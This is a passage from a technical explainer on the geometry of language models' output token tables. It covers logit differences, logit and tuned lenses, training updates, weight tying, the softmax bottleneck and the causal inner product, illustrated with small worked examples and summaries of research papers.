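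The length of **h** is the same for all tokens, so it affects how evenly the probability is spread but not which token is most probable. Halving **h** gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04. Setting the sampling temperature to 2 has the same effect because it divides every logit by 2.

### Why differences between rows carry the choice

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the softmax. For "cup" and "glass", this leaves

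log(*p*cup / *p*glass) = **h**·(**w**cup − **w**glass)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens. The rows for "cup" and "glass" differ by (0, 0.5), so the log-odds are 0.5 and "cup" is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as "glass". The rows for "cup" and "car" differ by (2, 1), so the log-odds are 5 and "cup" is about 148 times as likely as "car".

The first coordinate doesn't affect the choice between "cup" and "glass". Moving **h** from (2, 1) to (3, 1) leaves "cup" 1.65 times as likely as "glass" but makes it 1,097 times as likely as "car". The difference between two tokens' rows therefore shows what makes a model prefer one to the other.

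Row differences also show which parts of the model produced the preference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logits are a sum of separate contributions, because each layer only adds to the input token's vector. Normalisation complicates this only slightly. The usual treatment, described in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is to move the gains into the table and, for a given text, treat the division as multiplication by a constant.

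In the example, moving the gains into the rows turns them into (2, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0). Suppose that **x** = (3, 3) is the sum of the three vectors in this table:

| Source | Vector | "Cup" over "glass" | "Cup" over "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | (1, −1) | −0.17 | 1 |
| Attention | (0, 3) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feed-forward step, which works on each position separately | (2, 1) | 0.17 | 3 |
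| Total | (3, 3) | 0.5 | 5 |

Attention contributes most of the preference for "cup" over "glass", and the feed-forward step contributes most of the preference for "cup" over "car". These are only the direct contributions. Attention's output may also have influenced what the feed-forward step added, and removing any of the three vectors would change the number that normalisation divides by.

### A shift that changes no prediction

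Adding (5, 0) to every row changes the rows to (6, 1), (6, 0.5) and (4, 0) and raises all three logits by 10. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities are still 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004.

| | Original rows | Shifted rows | Shifted rows minus their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of "cup" and "car" | −0.71 | 0.99 | −0.96 |
| Cosine of "cup" and "glass" | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
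| Length of "cup" | 1.41 | 6.08 | 0.83 |
| Distance from "cup" to "car" | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Someone reading the shifted table might conclude that the model treats "cup" and "car" as near-synonyms, although its predictions are exactly the same as before. The length of a raw row and the cosine between two raw rows both depend on where the origin is, and only the differences between rows stay fixed.

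The shared drift that Biś and colleagues described is a shift of this kind. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) proposes subtracting the mean row from every row after each training step, which also leaves the gradients unchanged. Subtracting the mean row from a finished table before comparing its rows gives the same cosines whether or not the table had been shifted.

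Subtracting the mean row is still only a convention, since the mean counts a token that almost never occurs as much as "the". Subtracting the row of one chosen token would also remove the shift, but it would give different cosines. Centring also does not remove the freedom to stretch the axes. Doubling the second coordinate of every row and halving that of every hidden state leaves the predictions unchanged, but lowers the centred cosine of "cup" and "glass" from 0.80 to 0.55.

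In some models the shift is not entirely free:

- **Tied tables.** If the same rows also serve as the input table, shifting them changes what enters the first layer.
- **Capped logits.** Gemma 2 replaces each logit ℓ by 30 tanh(ℓ/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. With this cap, adding 10 to the logits of "cup" and "glass" would shrink their log-odds from 0.50 to 0.42, because the curve gets flatter further from zero.
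- **Rounding.** Computers store large numbers less precisely. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The top token should get a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128, it gets 0.091.

### Tokens that can never win

If we add a fourth token, "saucer", to the original rows at the midpoint of "cup" and "car", (0, 0.5), its logit is 0.5, the average of 3 and −2. For any hidden state, the dot product with a midpoint is the average of the dot products with the two ends. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so "saucer" can at best tie for first place. A model that always picks the most probable token therefore can't be relied on to produce it. A model that samples from the probabilities would still choose it about 5% of the time for this hidden state.

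More generally, without a bias, a token can't get the highest score if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' rows. Adding a bias can make this possible. For example, if "saucer" has a bias of 1 and the hidden state is (−0.5, 1), "saucer" scores 1.5, "cup" and "car" score 0.5, and "glass" scores 0. A sufficiently negative bias can stop a token from getting the highest score at any hidden state the model produces.

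To find out how often this happens, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for a hidden state at which each token would win. Token *t* wins at **h** if

(**w**ᵢ − **w**ₜ)·**h** + (*b*ᵢ − *b*ₜ) < 0 for every other token *i*

The standard method of linear programming can determine whether any **h** satisfies all these conditions, but it is slow for a large vocabulary, so Grivas and colleagues tried a quick search first. They started with **h** equal to the token's own row. If another token scored highest, they reflected **h** across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again, up to 2,500 times. They used linear programming only for tokens where this search found no suitable **h**.

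None of the seven language models tested, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never get the highest score. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had such tokens, and all 13 models came from the same collection. Nearly all the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognisable pieces of words. One, "erecti", came from rare medical terms and misspellings, which the model could spell with other tokens.

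The problem is rare partly because the models have many coordinates. With only two, some rows can easily surround another. In a simulation with 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expected no enclosed rows beyond about 30 coordinates, and the models they tested had at least 256. Seven language models from 2022 or earlier are a small sample, but current models have many more coordinates, which should make enclosed rows even rarer. The test shows that some vector would give a token the highest score, but not that any text leads the network to produce that vector.

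### Reading directions and intermediate states

The output table can also translate other vectors into tokens. The dot product of a direction **u** with each row gives every token a score, and the tokens can then be sorted by score. For **u** = (1, 0), "cup" and "glass" score 1 and "car" scores −1, so adding **u** to the hidden state favours "cup" and "glass" over "car". With the shifted rows, the scores would be 6, 6 and 4, and **u** would appear to promote all three tokens. Subtracting the average score gives 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33 in both cases.

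Tokens with long rows in the output table tend to have extreme scores for any direction, so the same tokens may top many lists. It helps to score a few random directions too, and ignore tokens that appear just as often in their lists.

The logit lens applies this idea to the hidden state after an intermediate layer, **x**ₗ, where *l* is the layer's number:

logit lens = softmax(**W** norm(**x**ₗ))

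Here **W** is the output table and norm is the model's final normalisation. The model computes its actual output by applying the same formula to **x**ₗ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens in effect sets those additions to zero. When the lens was introduced in 2020, its predictions for GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the lens to study why models sometimes produce a word they have been told to avoid. In a 28-layer model, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model produced it. The paper checked for every prompt that the lens matched the model's real output at the last layer, which is a useful test of the code. The paper infers from the near-zero values that the earlier layers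 have not yet activated the word, but those values could equally mean that the lens can't read those layers.

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that even when a reading is clear, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. Ferrando and colleagues describe a case of the second problem in Llama 2, where early layers write information along the directions that affect the logits least, and attention in later layers uses it. Those directions barely change the scores from a lens built on the output table.

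### Why the lens fails in early layers

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer represents tokens in the same way as the last one, but training doesn't require that. Leaving normalisation aside, suppose that an early layer has the state (−2, 1) and the later layers reverse the first coordinate, giving (2, 1), from which the model predicts "cup". The lens, applied to the early state, gives logits of −1, −1.5 and 2, so it predicts "car" with a probability of 0.93. The early state contains everything needed to predict "cup", but the output table gives that prediction only after the later layers reverse the first coordinate.

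*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports such failures in several families of models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the current token instead of the next one.

They also measured whether the lens systematically favours certain tokens. They averaged each token's probability over many positions and computed the KL divergence between the lens's averages and the final output's. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other.

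Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the later layers' additions don't average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the output table depends on. Second, the directions in which hidden states vary drift from layer to layer, and outlier coordinates may appear in some layers but not others. Because of such problems, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers. It treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

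### Lenses that translate first

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by learning a matrix **A**ₗ and an offset **b**ₗ for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(**W** norm(**A**ₗ**x**ₗ + **b**ₗ))

The offset represents the average of the missing additions, and the matrix converts the layer's directions into those of the last layer. In the example, a matrix that flips the sign of the first coordinate turns (−2, 1) into (2, 1), and the lens then gives "cup" its correct probability of 0.62.

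Training starts from an identity matrix, keeps the model and its output table fixed, and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, training rewards the lens less for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Each lens took 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens.

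On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions that mattered most to the lens from the model's hidden states tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is better evidence than accurate prediction alone, because a trained lens could in principle compute some of what the later layers compute. For example, if an early state encodes only that the current token is "New", the lens could learn that "York" often follows, even if the model hasn't computed that yet.

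The correction doesn't always help with visual tokens, the vectors through which a language model receives parts of an image. In *LatentLens* (2026), the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language model and image encoder, and lowered it for the other three. Too little data may explain part of the failure, since these lenses trained on about 1.15 million visual tokens, far fewer than the roughly 65 million text tokens Belrose and colleagues used.

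Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) derives the matrix from the model instead of fitting it to the final prediction. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For each layer, the paper computes the Jacobian from a hidden state to the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, and averages it over 1,000 prompts. The resulting Jacobian lens replaces **A**ₗ with this average and has no offset.

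The Jacobian lens also counts later positions, so it shows words the model is inclined to produce at some point, not only its guess for the next token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the next token instead. The Jacobian lens can read earlier layers than the logit lens, but its readings are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It also covers only concepts with their own token, and because it averages over many prompts, it can't represent an effect that reverses from one context to another.

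### The shape of real logits

The example has three logits, while a real model has tens or hundreds of thousands at every position. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted them from highest to lowest in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They ran the models on ten books and found that the top 2,000 logits closely follow

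ℓ(*r*) ≈ *μ* − *α* log *r*

where *r* is a token's rank and *μ* varies with the text. A straight line against log *r* explained about 99% of the variance. The slope *α* averaged between 1.41 and 1.70 in every model.

After the softmax, this line becomes a power law: the probability at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^*α*, where *α* is the slope. With a slope of 1.6, the second token is a third as likely as the first, and the tenth is one fortieth as likely. If the line held exactly over a vocabulary of 50,000, the top token would have a probability of 44%, and the top ten together would have 82%. With a slope of 0.2, which Narashiman and colleagues measured in untrained Pythia models, the top token would have a probability of 0.014%.

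The straight line itself is little evidence about language, because sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit a line just as well, with a slope of about 0.3. Narashiman and colleagues therefore treat the steeper slope as the learned part. But multiplying all the logits by five also multiplies the slope by five, so normally distributed numbers with five times the spread would have a slope of 1.5. The steeper slope may therefore mainly show that training spreads the logits out. The changes during training are more informative. In Pythia-410M, the line explained 99% of the variance in the top 500 logits at the start, only 68% after 64 steps, and 99% again by step 512, when the slope had reached 1.13.

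The slope also varies with the text. It tends to be steeper when the model is more certain, but its correlation with uncertainty is only −0.33, so the slope can't replace the probabilities.

The regular shape lets us approximate the whole distribution from its highest logits. Narashiman and colleagues kept the top 500, fitted the line to them, and used it to fill in the others. On average, this put only 3% of the probability at the wrong ranks. The method estimates the probability of the token at a given rank, such as 3,000, but doesn't identify the token.

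## How training and width shape the output token table

Training on each position in the text updates every row of the output table. The loss determines the direction and size of each update, and these largely explain which tokens end up with similar rows.

### One training step

If token *y* comes next, the loss is −log *p*ᵧ, which equals −ℓᵧ + log Σ exp(ℓⱼ). Raising a logit ℓᵢ changes this loss at a rate of *p*ᵢ, minus 1 if *i* is the token that came next. Since ℓᵢ = **w**ᵢ·**h**, changing a row affects the loss only through the part of the change that lies along **h**. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore makes these changes:

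- the token that came next: **w**ᵧ ← **w**ᵧ + η(1 − *p*ᵧ)**h**
- every other token: **w**ᵢ ← **w**ᵢ − η*p*ᵢ**h**

Take **h** = (2, 1) and the rows for "cup", "glass" and "car" again, and suppose that "glass" comes next. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step looks like this:

| Token | Old row | Old probability | Move | New row | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 1) | 0.62 | −0.062 **h** | (0.876, 0.938) | 0.47 |
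| glass | (1, 0.5) | 0.38 | +0.062 **h** | (1.125, 0.562) | 0.53 |
| car | (−1, 0) | 0.004 | −0.0004 **h** | (−1.001, −0.0004) | 0.004 |

"Car" hardly moves because the model already gave it almost no probability. The three moves add up to zero, as they do at every step, so plain gradient descent never changes the mean row. The shared drift of the rows that Biś and colleagues described must have another cause. Adam may cause it, because it rescales each number in the table separately, so the moves no longer cancel.

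### Shared contexts and rare tokens

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the same update for a whole dataset. Each context moves a token's row along that context's hidden state, in proportion both to how common the context is and to how far the token's actual frequency in that context exceeds the model's prediction.

Suppose "cup" and "glass" each follow "She drank from the" half of the time, "car" never does, and an untrained model gives each a probability of 1/3. On average, the rows of "cup" and "glass" move towards the hidden state by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of its length times the learning rate, and the row of "car" moves away by 1/3 of that length times the learning rate. These average updates stop once the model predicts 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Two tokens with the same frequencies in every context get the same average updates, so their rows end up nearly equal, apart from what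 remains of their random starting values.

For a rare token, the pushes away from hidden states outweigh the pushes toward them. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of about 0.00002, so one occurrence of a token offsets about 50,000 pushes away. A token that occurs once in a million positions gets about twenty times that many. Its row moves away from the average hidden state until its probability is about one in a million, which means its logit drops by about ln 20, or 3.

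These pushes are nearly the same for all rare tokens, which is how Gao and colleagues explained anisotropy. The rows of two rare tokens may therefore have a high cosine only because both tokens are rare.

### Predicting the table from the training text

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, derive a way to predict the cosines between rows from the text alone:

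1. Make a grid with a row for each token and a column for each distinct context. Enter 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract each column's average from the column.
3. Use the cosine between two rows of the grid as the prediction for the two tokens' output rows, and the cosine between two columns as the prediction for the two contexts' hidden states.

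Here is a grid for three contexts:

| | She drank from the | He washed the | They drove the |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| glass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| van | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the subtraction, "cup" and "glass" have a cosine of 1, and "car" and "van" have a cosine of 0.40. "Cup" has a higher cosine with "car" (−0.78) than with "van" (−0.89) because one context allows both "cup" and "car". The hidden states for "She drank from the" and "He washed the" should have a cosine of 0.58.

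The grid records whether a token follows a context but not how often. Softmax gives a token a probability of exactly zero only if its logit is infinitely far below another, so training keeps widening the gap between the logits of tokens that do and don't follow a context. The differences among tokens that do follow it settle at finite values. For example, if "cup" follows a context three times as often as "glass", its logit ends up higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The growing gaps depend only on the grid's pattern of ones and zeros, and they eventually dominate the directions of the vectors. The vectors for two contexts with the same possible next tokens should therefore approach a cosine similarity of 1, even if the tokens' frequencies differ.

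Zhao and colleagues tested this on transformers trained on simple children's stories. They trained one with 128 coordinates, using about 400 distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 104 tokens, until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The cosines in this model closely resembled the predicted ones. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar hidden states, and verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar rows in the output token table.

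The proof assumes that the network can give every context any hidden state, that there are at least as many coordinates as tokens, and that training continues to the lowest possible loss. Even then, the centred grid is exact only in symmetric cases. Large language models are far from meeting these conditions, partly because they have many more tokens than coordinates. The theory shows how similar rows can arise, but it can't reliably predict cosines in such a model.

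*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses a singular value decomposition to split the centred grid into perpendicular directions. For a simplified loss, it proves that training learns each direction in a time inversely proportional to its singular value, so the directions that account for most of the grid are learned first. In a small transformer trained on statements about organisms, the distinction between animals and plants appeared within 20 passes through the data, and finer distinctions such as "lives in water" appeared between 40 and 200 passes.

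In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's larger datasets, single directions of this kind had no readable meaning. Grouping tokens by the combination of signs (positive or negative) of their values on the five to seven strongest directions produced groups such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers, and the method also produced readable groups from GPT-2's token table. They judged the groups by reading the top 40 members of each, but words that are close in the whole space can also form readable groups when the axes are arbitrary.

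A more basic difficulty for the theory is that almost every long context occurs only once in the training text, and so has only one next token. Two contexts with different next tokens therefore have none in common. According to the theory, training should make all such contexts equally dissimilar, yet language models represent similarities between them. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this with artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In one language, each input names a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes, and the only correct answer is a single token for the colour and shape together, such as "red circle". Early in training, hidden states for red circles resembled those for red squares, even though they never shared an answer. After 10,000 passes through the data, the largest model's hidden states had moved towards equal separation.

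Hidden states can therefore be similar for reasons other than shared next tokens. In this language, inputs about red things also share tokens, which makes it easy for the network to treat them alike. Large models stop training well before reaching the lowest possible loss, so they may stay in the early phase, but Zhao and colleagues tested only small models.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) assumes that words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words by category. From this it derives that the leading principal directions of word2vec vectors should separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. The paper found this pattern in word2vec and in the output table of Google's Gemma. The derivation covers only word2vec, so the match in Gemma suggests, but doesn't establish, that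 the same explanation applies there.

### How input and output tables differ

A token's output row has to reflect which contexts come before the token, while its input row has to help predict what comes after it. For example, "a" and "an" both fit after "She ate", so their output rows should be similar, but different words can follow them, so their input rows have to differ.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports that in several models with separate tables, a token's input and output vectors are almost at right angles. The two tables may still arrange tokens similarly, since rotating one table would change the cosines between the tables but not those within either table. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) therefore fits a map from one table to the other before comparing them. The paper uses two versions of OLMo-1B, an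 open language model with a billion parameters. One ties its tables, and the other, trained on a later version of the same dataset, keeps them separate.

The table shows the average cosine similarity between a token's vectors in the two token tables, and the share of its ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both.

| Tables compared | No map | Best rotation | Best linear map | Shared neighbours |
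|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and separate output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 | 45.5% |
| Separate output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 73.3% |
| Separate input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 49.6% |

Fitting a map produces some agreement even between unrelated tables. With 2,048 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, two random tables would score about 0.17 after the best rotation and 0.20 after the best linear map. All the fitted values are well above these baselines, and the tied table is clearly closer to an output table than to an input table.

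Two other comparisons point the same way, the first more strongly. The tied table of Qwen3-4B shares 71% of its neighbours with Qwen3-8B's output table and 37% with its input table. The tied table of GPT-Neo-2.7B shares 41% with Pythia-2.8B's output table and 37% with its input table. Pythia's two tables share 61% with each other, so differences between model families can matter more than tying.

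Lopardo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the gradients. During the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient reaching the table came from its use at the output. Judging from the update rule, one reason may be that each prediction sends a gradient to every row through the output, but only to the rows for tokens in the text through the input. When the tables are separate, the output table also changes faster. After 20,000 steps, its rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input table.

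To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained a tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, its similarity to the separate output table was 0.369, down from 0.384 in an unmodified run. Its similarity to the input table was 0.222, up from 0.216. Perplexity got slightly worse, from 35.7 to 36.6, and results on other benchmarks were mixed.

Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are tiny and come from one run each. At the 70:30 ratio measured earlier, multiplying the input gradients by five should have raised their share of the total gradient to about two-thirds, yet the table still looked much more like an output table. The relative size of the gradients can therefore explain only part of the result.

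Tying may also make the early layers less useful. When a tuned lens was applied to the input of the first layer, its prediction differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits in the untied one. Lopardo and colleagues note that later layers may make up for this.

### Row length and word frequency

After 10,000 steps, the rows of OLMo's separate input table still had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they started. In the separate output table and the tied table, length increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreased for the most frequent tokens. The update rule may explain both trends. Frequent tokens get more strong pushes towards hidden states, but the most frequent, such as "the", follow so many kinds of context that the pushes partly cancel.

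A longer row therefore doesn't mean that a word is more important or more specific, and adding the same vector to every row would change the lengths anyway.

### Taking word similarity from a tied table

In a tied table, a high cosine between two tokens mainly means that they fit after the same contexts. This helps find words that could replace each other in a sentence, but opposites also end up close together, and the cosine may hide differences in what follows each word. Many smaller models have tied tables, including the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters, while Qwen3 models from 8 billion up have separate input and output tables.

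What counts as a high cosine also differs between models. For each input table, Guha added two standard deviations to the mean cosine over all pairs of tokens, which gave 0.21 for Qwen3-4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. A cosine of 0.15 would therefore be unremarkable in Qwen3-4B but very high in Qwen3-8B. Most tables with such a wide spread are tied, but gpt-oss-120b has separate tables and a value of 0.23, while Gemma 3 27B is tied and has a value of only 0.07.

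Before interpreting similarities in a tied table, it helps to subtract the mean row and compare each cosine with those of random pairs of similar frequency. Very rare tokens are best left out because they look too similar. In a separate input table, they look unrelated to everything instead, because a token that hardly ever occurs keeps most of its random starting vector.

### What a limited width rules out

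The number of coordinates limits which sets of predictions a model can make. The logits for many contexts form a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token. This matrix is the product of the hidden states and the output table, so its rank is at most *D*, the number of coordinates. Every column is therefore a fixed weighted sum of *D* suitably chosen columns. For example, with the original rows for "cup", "glass" and "car", the logit of "car" always equals that of "cup" minus twice that of "glass", here 3 − 5 = −2.

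With only three tokens, this allows any set of probabilities, because two coordinates can set two log-odds freely. But if "saucer" is added again, its logit is always the average of those of "cup" and "car", so its probability is the square root of the product of theirs. If "cup" has a probability of 0.4 and "car" 0.001, "saucer" must have 0.02, even if 0.3 would be right. Moving the row of "saucer" could correct this context, but it would impose a different fixed relation in all other contexts.

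Yang and colleagues described this limit in 2018, and it is now known as the softmax bottleneck. If the logarithms of the true probabilities form a matrix of rank above *D* + 1, no choice of rows and hidden states can reproduce them all. (The extra 1 comes from the softmax, which subtracts the same number from all the logits of a context.)

The limit doesn't prevent a model from predicting the best next token. Godey and Artzi prove that two coordinates are enough for this, whatever the size of the vocabulary:

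1. Give each token a row at a different point on a circle of radius 1.
2. For each context, point the hidden state in the direction of the best token's row. That token then has the highest logit, because every other row is at an angle to the hidden state.
3. Adjust the hidden state's length. Near zero, all tokens have equal probability, and as the length grows, the best token's probability approaches 1. Some length in between gives the correct value.

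Two coordinates would not work in practice. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on the unit circle, giving one token a probability of 0.9 requires a hidden state with a norm of about 370 million. With random unit-length rows in 4,096 coordinates, a norm of about 13 is enough. Godey and Artzi cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends the argument from the most likely token to the several most likely ones. The softmax bottleneck therefore mainly limits how precisely a model can set the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

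### Whether the same limit slows down training

The gradient with respect to the logits has one number per token, which is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. Backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the output table to get the hidden-state gradient, which has only *D* numbers. When "glass" comes next in the example, the logit gradient is (0.62, −0.62, 0.004) and the hidden-state gradient is (−0.01, 0.31). A training step therefore lowers the second coordinate, which favours "cup" over "glass".

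Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient is lost at the output table, meaning the part perpendicular to every logit change a new hidden state could produce. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, this part had 95% to 99% of the gradient's length. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared total, so the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of the gradient's length when the lost part has 95%, and 14% when the lost part has 99%. A random table with 4,096 coordinates and 128,000 tokens would lose about 98%, so trained tables don't seem to preserve the gradient much better than random ones.

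The surviving part of the gradient also reinforces tokens related to the correct token. In "John Wayne was born on May 26th", the gradient for "May" in GPT-2 models partly reinforced other months, as well as "Might", "Must" and "Maya". A token has one output row for all its senses, so that row's neighbours can reflect several of them.

Godey and Artzi tested whether the loss of gradient matters by training eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but a narrower step before the output table limited the rank of the logits.

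| Rank of the logits | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 |
| 128 | 46.3 |
| 512 | 49.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 |

The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with rank 32, so it trained about 16 times as fast. But few language models have a width anywhere near 32, and the scores improve little above rank 1,024. Lowering the rank also restricts which predictions the model can make, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lost gradient from that of the softmax bottleneck.

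Their second experiment avoids this problem with a language that even a narrow model can represent. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so the model only has to copy the previous symbol. A transformer with 576 coordinates learned this with 1,024 symbols. Learning became harder as the number of symbols grew, and with 131,072 symbols no learning rate they tried worked properly.

The amount of data stayed the same, however, so each symbol became rarer as the vocabulary grew. Training used 640,000 sequences, which is 625 per symbol in the smallest vocabulary but only about five in the largest. A sequence repeats its symbol 64 times, so each symbol in the largest vocabulary still appeared about 300 times, but those repetitions are much less varied than 300 separate examples. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from too little data per symbol.

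In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) isolated the effect of the gradient by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent to the layers below, leaving the logits and the updates to the output table unchanged. The experiments confirmed that the output table compresses the gradient strongly, but did not establish that this harms training. None of the alternatives tested reliably improved on well-tuned standard training. Godey and Artzi's own attempted remedies, such as pushing the columns of the output table towards right angles, had all slowed training.

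Murugan also points out that the missing part of the gradient still trains the output table. The layers below couldn't have used it at that step, since by definition no small change to the hidden state produces those logit changes with the current rows. Calling it "lost" is therefore misleading, although a wider model could still learn faster because its hidden states can change the logits in more ways.

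*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats both bottlenecks as real problems and adds a second route for predictions and gradients alongside the output table. Better results from such a model wouldn't settle the dispute, because the second route changes both what the model can predict and how it learns.

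## Measuring distance between hidden states by its effect on the prediction

Two changes to a hidden state can be equally long and have very different effects on the next token. Take the output rows for "cup" (1, 1), "glass" (1, 0.5) and "car" (−1, 0) again, start from the final hidden state (2, 1), and move it by a distance of 2 along either coordinate:

| Change | New hidden state | cup | glass | car |
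|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| (2, 0) | (4, 1) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| (0, −2) | (2, −1) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The step along the first coordinate makes an improbable token even less probable, while the step along the second makes "glass" the most likely token. Both steps have the same Euclidean length. Euclidean distance also counts changes to the hidden state that leave every prediction unchanged. Researchers have proposed instead using a different dot product, under which independent concepts are at right angles, or directly comparing the predictions before and after the change.

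### The causal inner product

An inner product generalises the dot product and defines lengths and angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose an inner product based on how concepts should relate to each other. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. The changes from English to French and from male to female are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations, but the changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because you can't make both to a word at once.

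A causal inner product is one that puts the directions of separable concepts at right angles. The version that Park and colleagues use is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between output rows, and C is the covariance matrix of all the rows, with each token counted once. The formula rests on an assumption about the vocabulary. If you draw a word at random and learn that it is French, that tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Readings of the two concepts should therefore be uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Whitening the rows, by multiplying each by C^(−1/2), gives them equal variance in every direction, and two directions then give uncorrelated readings exactly when they are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product of two whitened differences equals uᵀC⁻¹v, so the causal inner product amounts to whitening the output table first.

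Four made-up rows show the effect:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The step from male to female is u = (1, 0) and the step from English to French is v = (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Across the four words, the coordinates have variances of 0.5 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25. With these values in the covariance matrix C, uᵀC⁻¹v is exactly 0.

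The inverse covariance can also be used to change one concept in a hidden state without changing the other. Adding the row difference (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the logit of "queen" by 1 relative to "king", but it also raises "roi" by 1. Multiplying the difference by C⁻¹ gives (4, −4). Adding a quarter of that, (1, −1), still raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king" but doesn't change "roi" relative to "king".

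One advantage of whitening over the ordinary cosine is that the causal inner product keeps its value under any stretch that the probabilities don't determine. If an invertible matrix stretches the output rows, C changes in a way that exactly cancels the stretch. However, the requirement of right angles doesn't fully determine the formula. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, it leaves 4,096 numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. Setting them all to 1 gives the formula above.

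### Tests on LLaMA-2

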